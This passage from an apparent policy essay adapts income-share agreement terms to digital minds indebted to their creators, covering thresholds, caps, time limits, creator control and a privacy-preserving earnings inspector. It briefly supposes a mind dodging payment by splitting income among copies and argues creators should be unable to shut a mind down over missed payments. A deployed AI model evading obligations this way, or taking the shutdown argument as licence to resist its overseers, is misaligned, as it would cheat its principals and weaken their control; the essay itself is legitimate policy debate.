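An income threshold is easy to carry over from student agreements, but it needs a different level. If lawmakers set it at a digital mind's bare running costs, it will fall as hardware gets cheaper and leave the mind with almost nothing, so it should also leave room for saving. To stop a mind from avoiding payment by dividing its income among copies, the threshold would have to apply to the combined income of closely related copies, with an allowance for the cost of running each one.

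A payment cap may protect digital minds better than it protects students. It limits the creator's return to a multiple of what the creator spent, so it works even when the mind has no other offers. But it also lets a very successful mind become rich. In *Debatable AI Persons*, on his eschwitz blog, Schwitzgebel warns that systems with full economic rights could accumulate enormous wealth if they were good at something like securities arbitrage, and that these systems might not be persons. A government that shared this worry could tax them, whereas removing the cap would only send more of the money to their creators.

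A time limit on payments would suit digital minds too, but it can't replace the cap, because a mind that earns a great deal could within a few years pay its creator many times what it cost to create. Time without work should count towards the limit, as it did at Purdue, so that a mind that fails to find work is eventually free of the debt.

Keeping creators from controlling the minds that owe them money would be harder than keeping investors from controlling graduates. A creator may own the computer that the mind runs on and be able to pause the mind, edit it or read its thoughts. Investors have no such power over graduates. In that case, a clause that gives the creator no control rights would do little to protect the mind. The mind would need a right to move to another provider, and the creator would have to be unable to shut it down over a missed payment.

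Checking the mind's income doesn't require that kind of access. Bostrom and Shulman describe a digital inspector that could examine a private computer, report whether anyone had broken the law, and then discard its memory of everything else. A similar inspector could report a mind's earnings and nothing else. Yale had no check this good and relied largely on what graduates told it.

Disclosure before signing can't protect a mind that doesn't exist yet. A new mind should still get a clear account of what it owes, so that it can plan and challenge mistakes, but someone with no stake in its earnings would have to examine the terms before its creation and have the power to reject them. Bostrom and Shulman argue that the law must regulate the creation of digital minds by profit-seeking firms, because such firms may lack a parent's normal sympathies. A regulator could refuse permission to create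 any mind whose expected income wouldn't cover both the creator's claim and an adequate life.
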